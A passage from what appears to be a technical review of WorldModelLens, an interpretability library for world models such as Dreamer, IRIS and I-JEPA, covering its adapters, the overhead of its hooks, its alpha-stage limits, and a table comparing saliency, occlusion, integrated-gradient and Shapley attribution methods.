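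WorldModelLens, by Challagundla and colleagues, is the only one of the three libraries designed for world models. It supports PlaNet, three versions of Dreamer, TD-MPC2, IRIS, I-JEPA, Decision Transformer and an early world model by Ha and Schmidhuber. Each model needs a small adapter that defines how to encode an observation, advance the state, start a sequence and sample a code. The software can then record internal values at each time step, overwrite them and replay a rollout.

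WorldModelLens combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad for attribution. The paper doesn't list pixel occlusion among its methods, but an analyst could add it by running the model on edited frames. Challagundla and colleagues write that the full set of analyses applies to every supported model without modification. But integrated gradients can't trace a reward predicted by IRIS back to the pixels, because IRIS has no gradient connecting them and a shared interface can't supply one.

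The software reads internal values through hooks, which are points in the model where it can record or change a value. Challagundla and colleagues measured their cost on I-JEPA:

| Setting | Time per step | Compared with no hooks |
|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 202.5 ms | – |
| Hooks in place but idle | 227.4 ms | 12% slower |
| Recording every internal value | 1,360.4 ms | 6.7 times as long |

The paper argues that the 12% overhead is low enough to leave the hooks in place during training. The figures are provisional because it does not yet report the hardware or the variation between runs. The overhead could also differ for a smaller or recurrent model.

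WorldModelLens is alpha software. Its only full demonstration is on I-JEPA, and some of its adapters rebuild a model's design instead of loading the published weights. A saliency map from such an adapter would explain the rebuilt model, which may depend on different parts of the image than the published one. All three libraries use PyTorch, but the official DreamerV3 code uses JAX, so an analyst needs a PyTorch version of that model.

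### Choosing a method

The costs in this table are for one target and 16 frames, without repeated random draws:

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main failure | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The model's weights and an unbroken gradient from the target to the pixels | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Misses inputs when the prediction has reached a ceiling | Which pixels would alter the predicted reward if they changed slightly? |
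| Occlusion | The ability to run the model on edited frames with the same random draws | 1,025 forward passes | Misses redundant inputs and can measure a reaction to the fill | Would the predicted reward change if the ball disappeared? |
| Integrated gradients | The same as gradient saliency, plus a suitable baseline | About 50 forward and 50 backward passes | Depends on the baseline and on unfamiliar frames along the path | How do the frames share the credit for a reward above the baseline's? |
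| Shapley values | The same as occlusion | About 102,000 forward passes for 100 random orders | Takes many runs, most of which hide much of the input | How much does each frame add when several show the same thing? |
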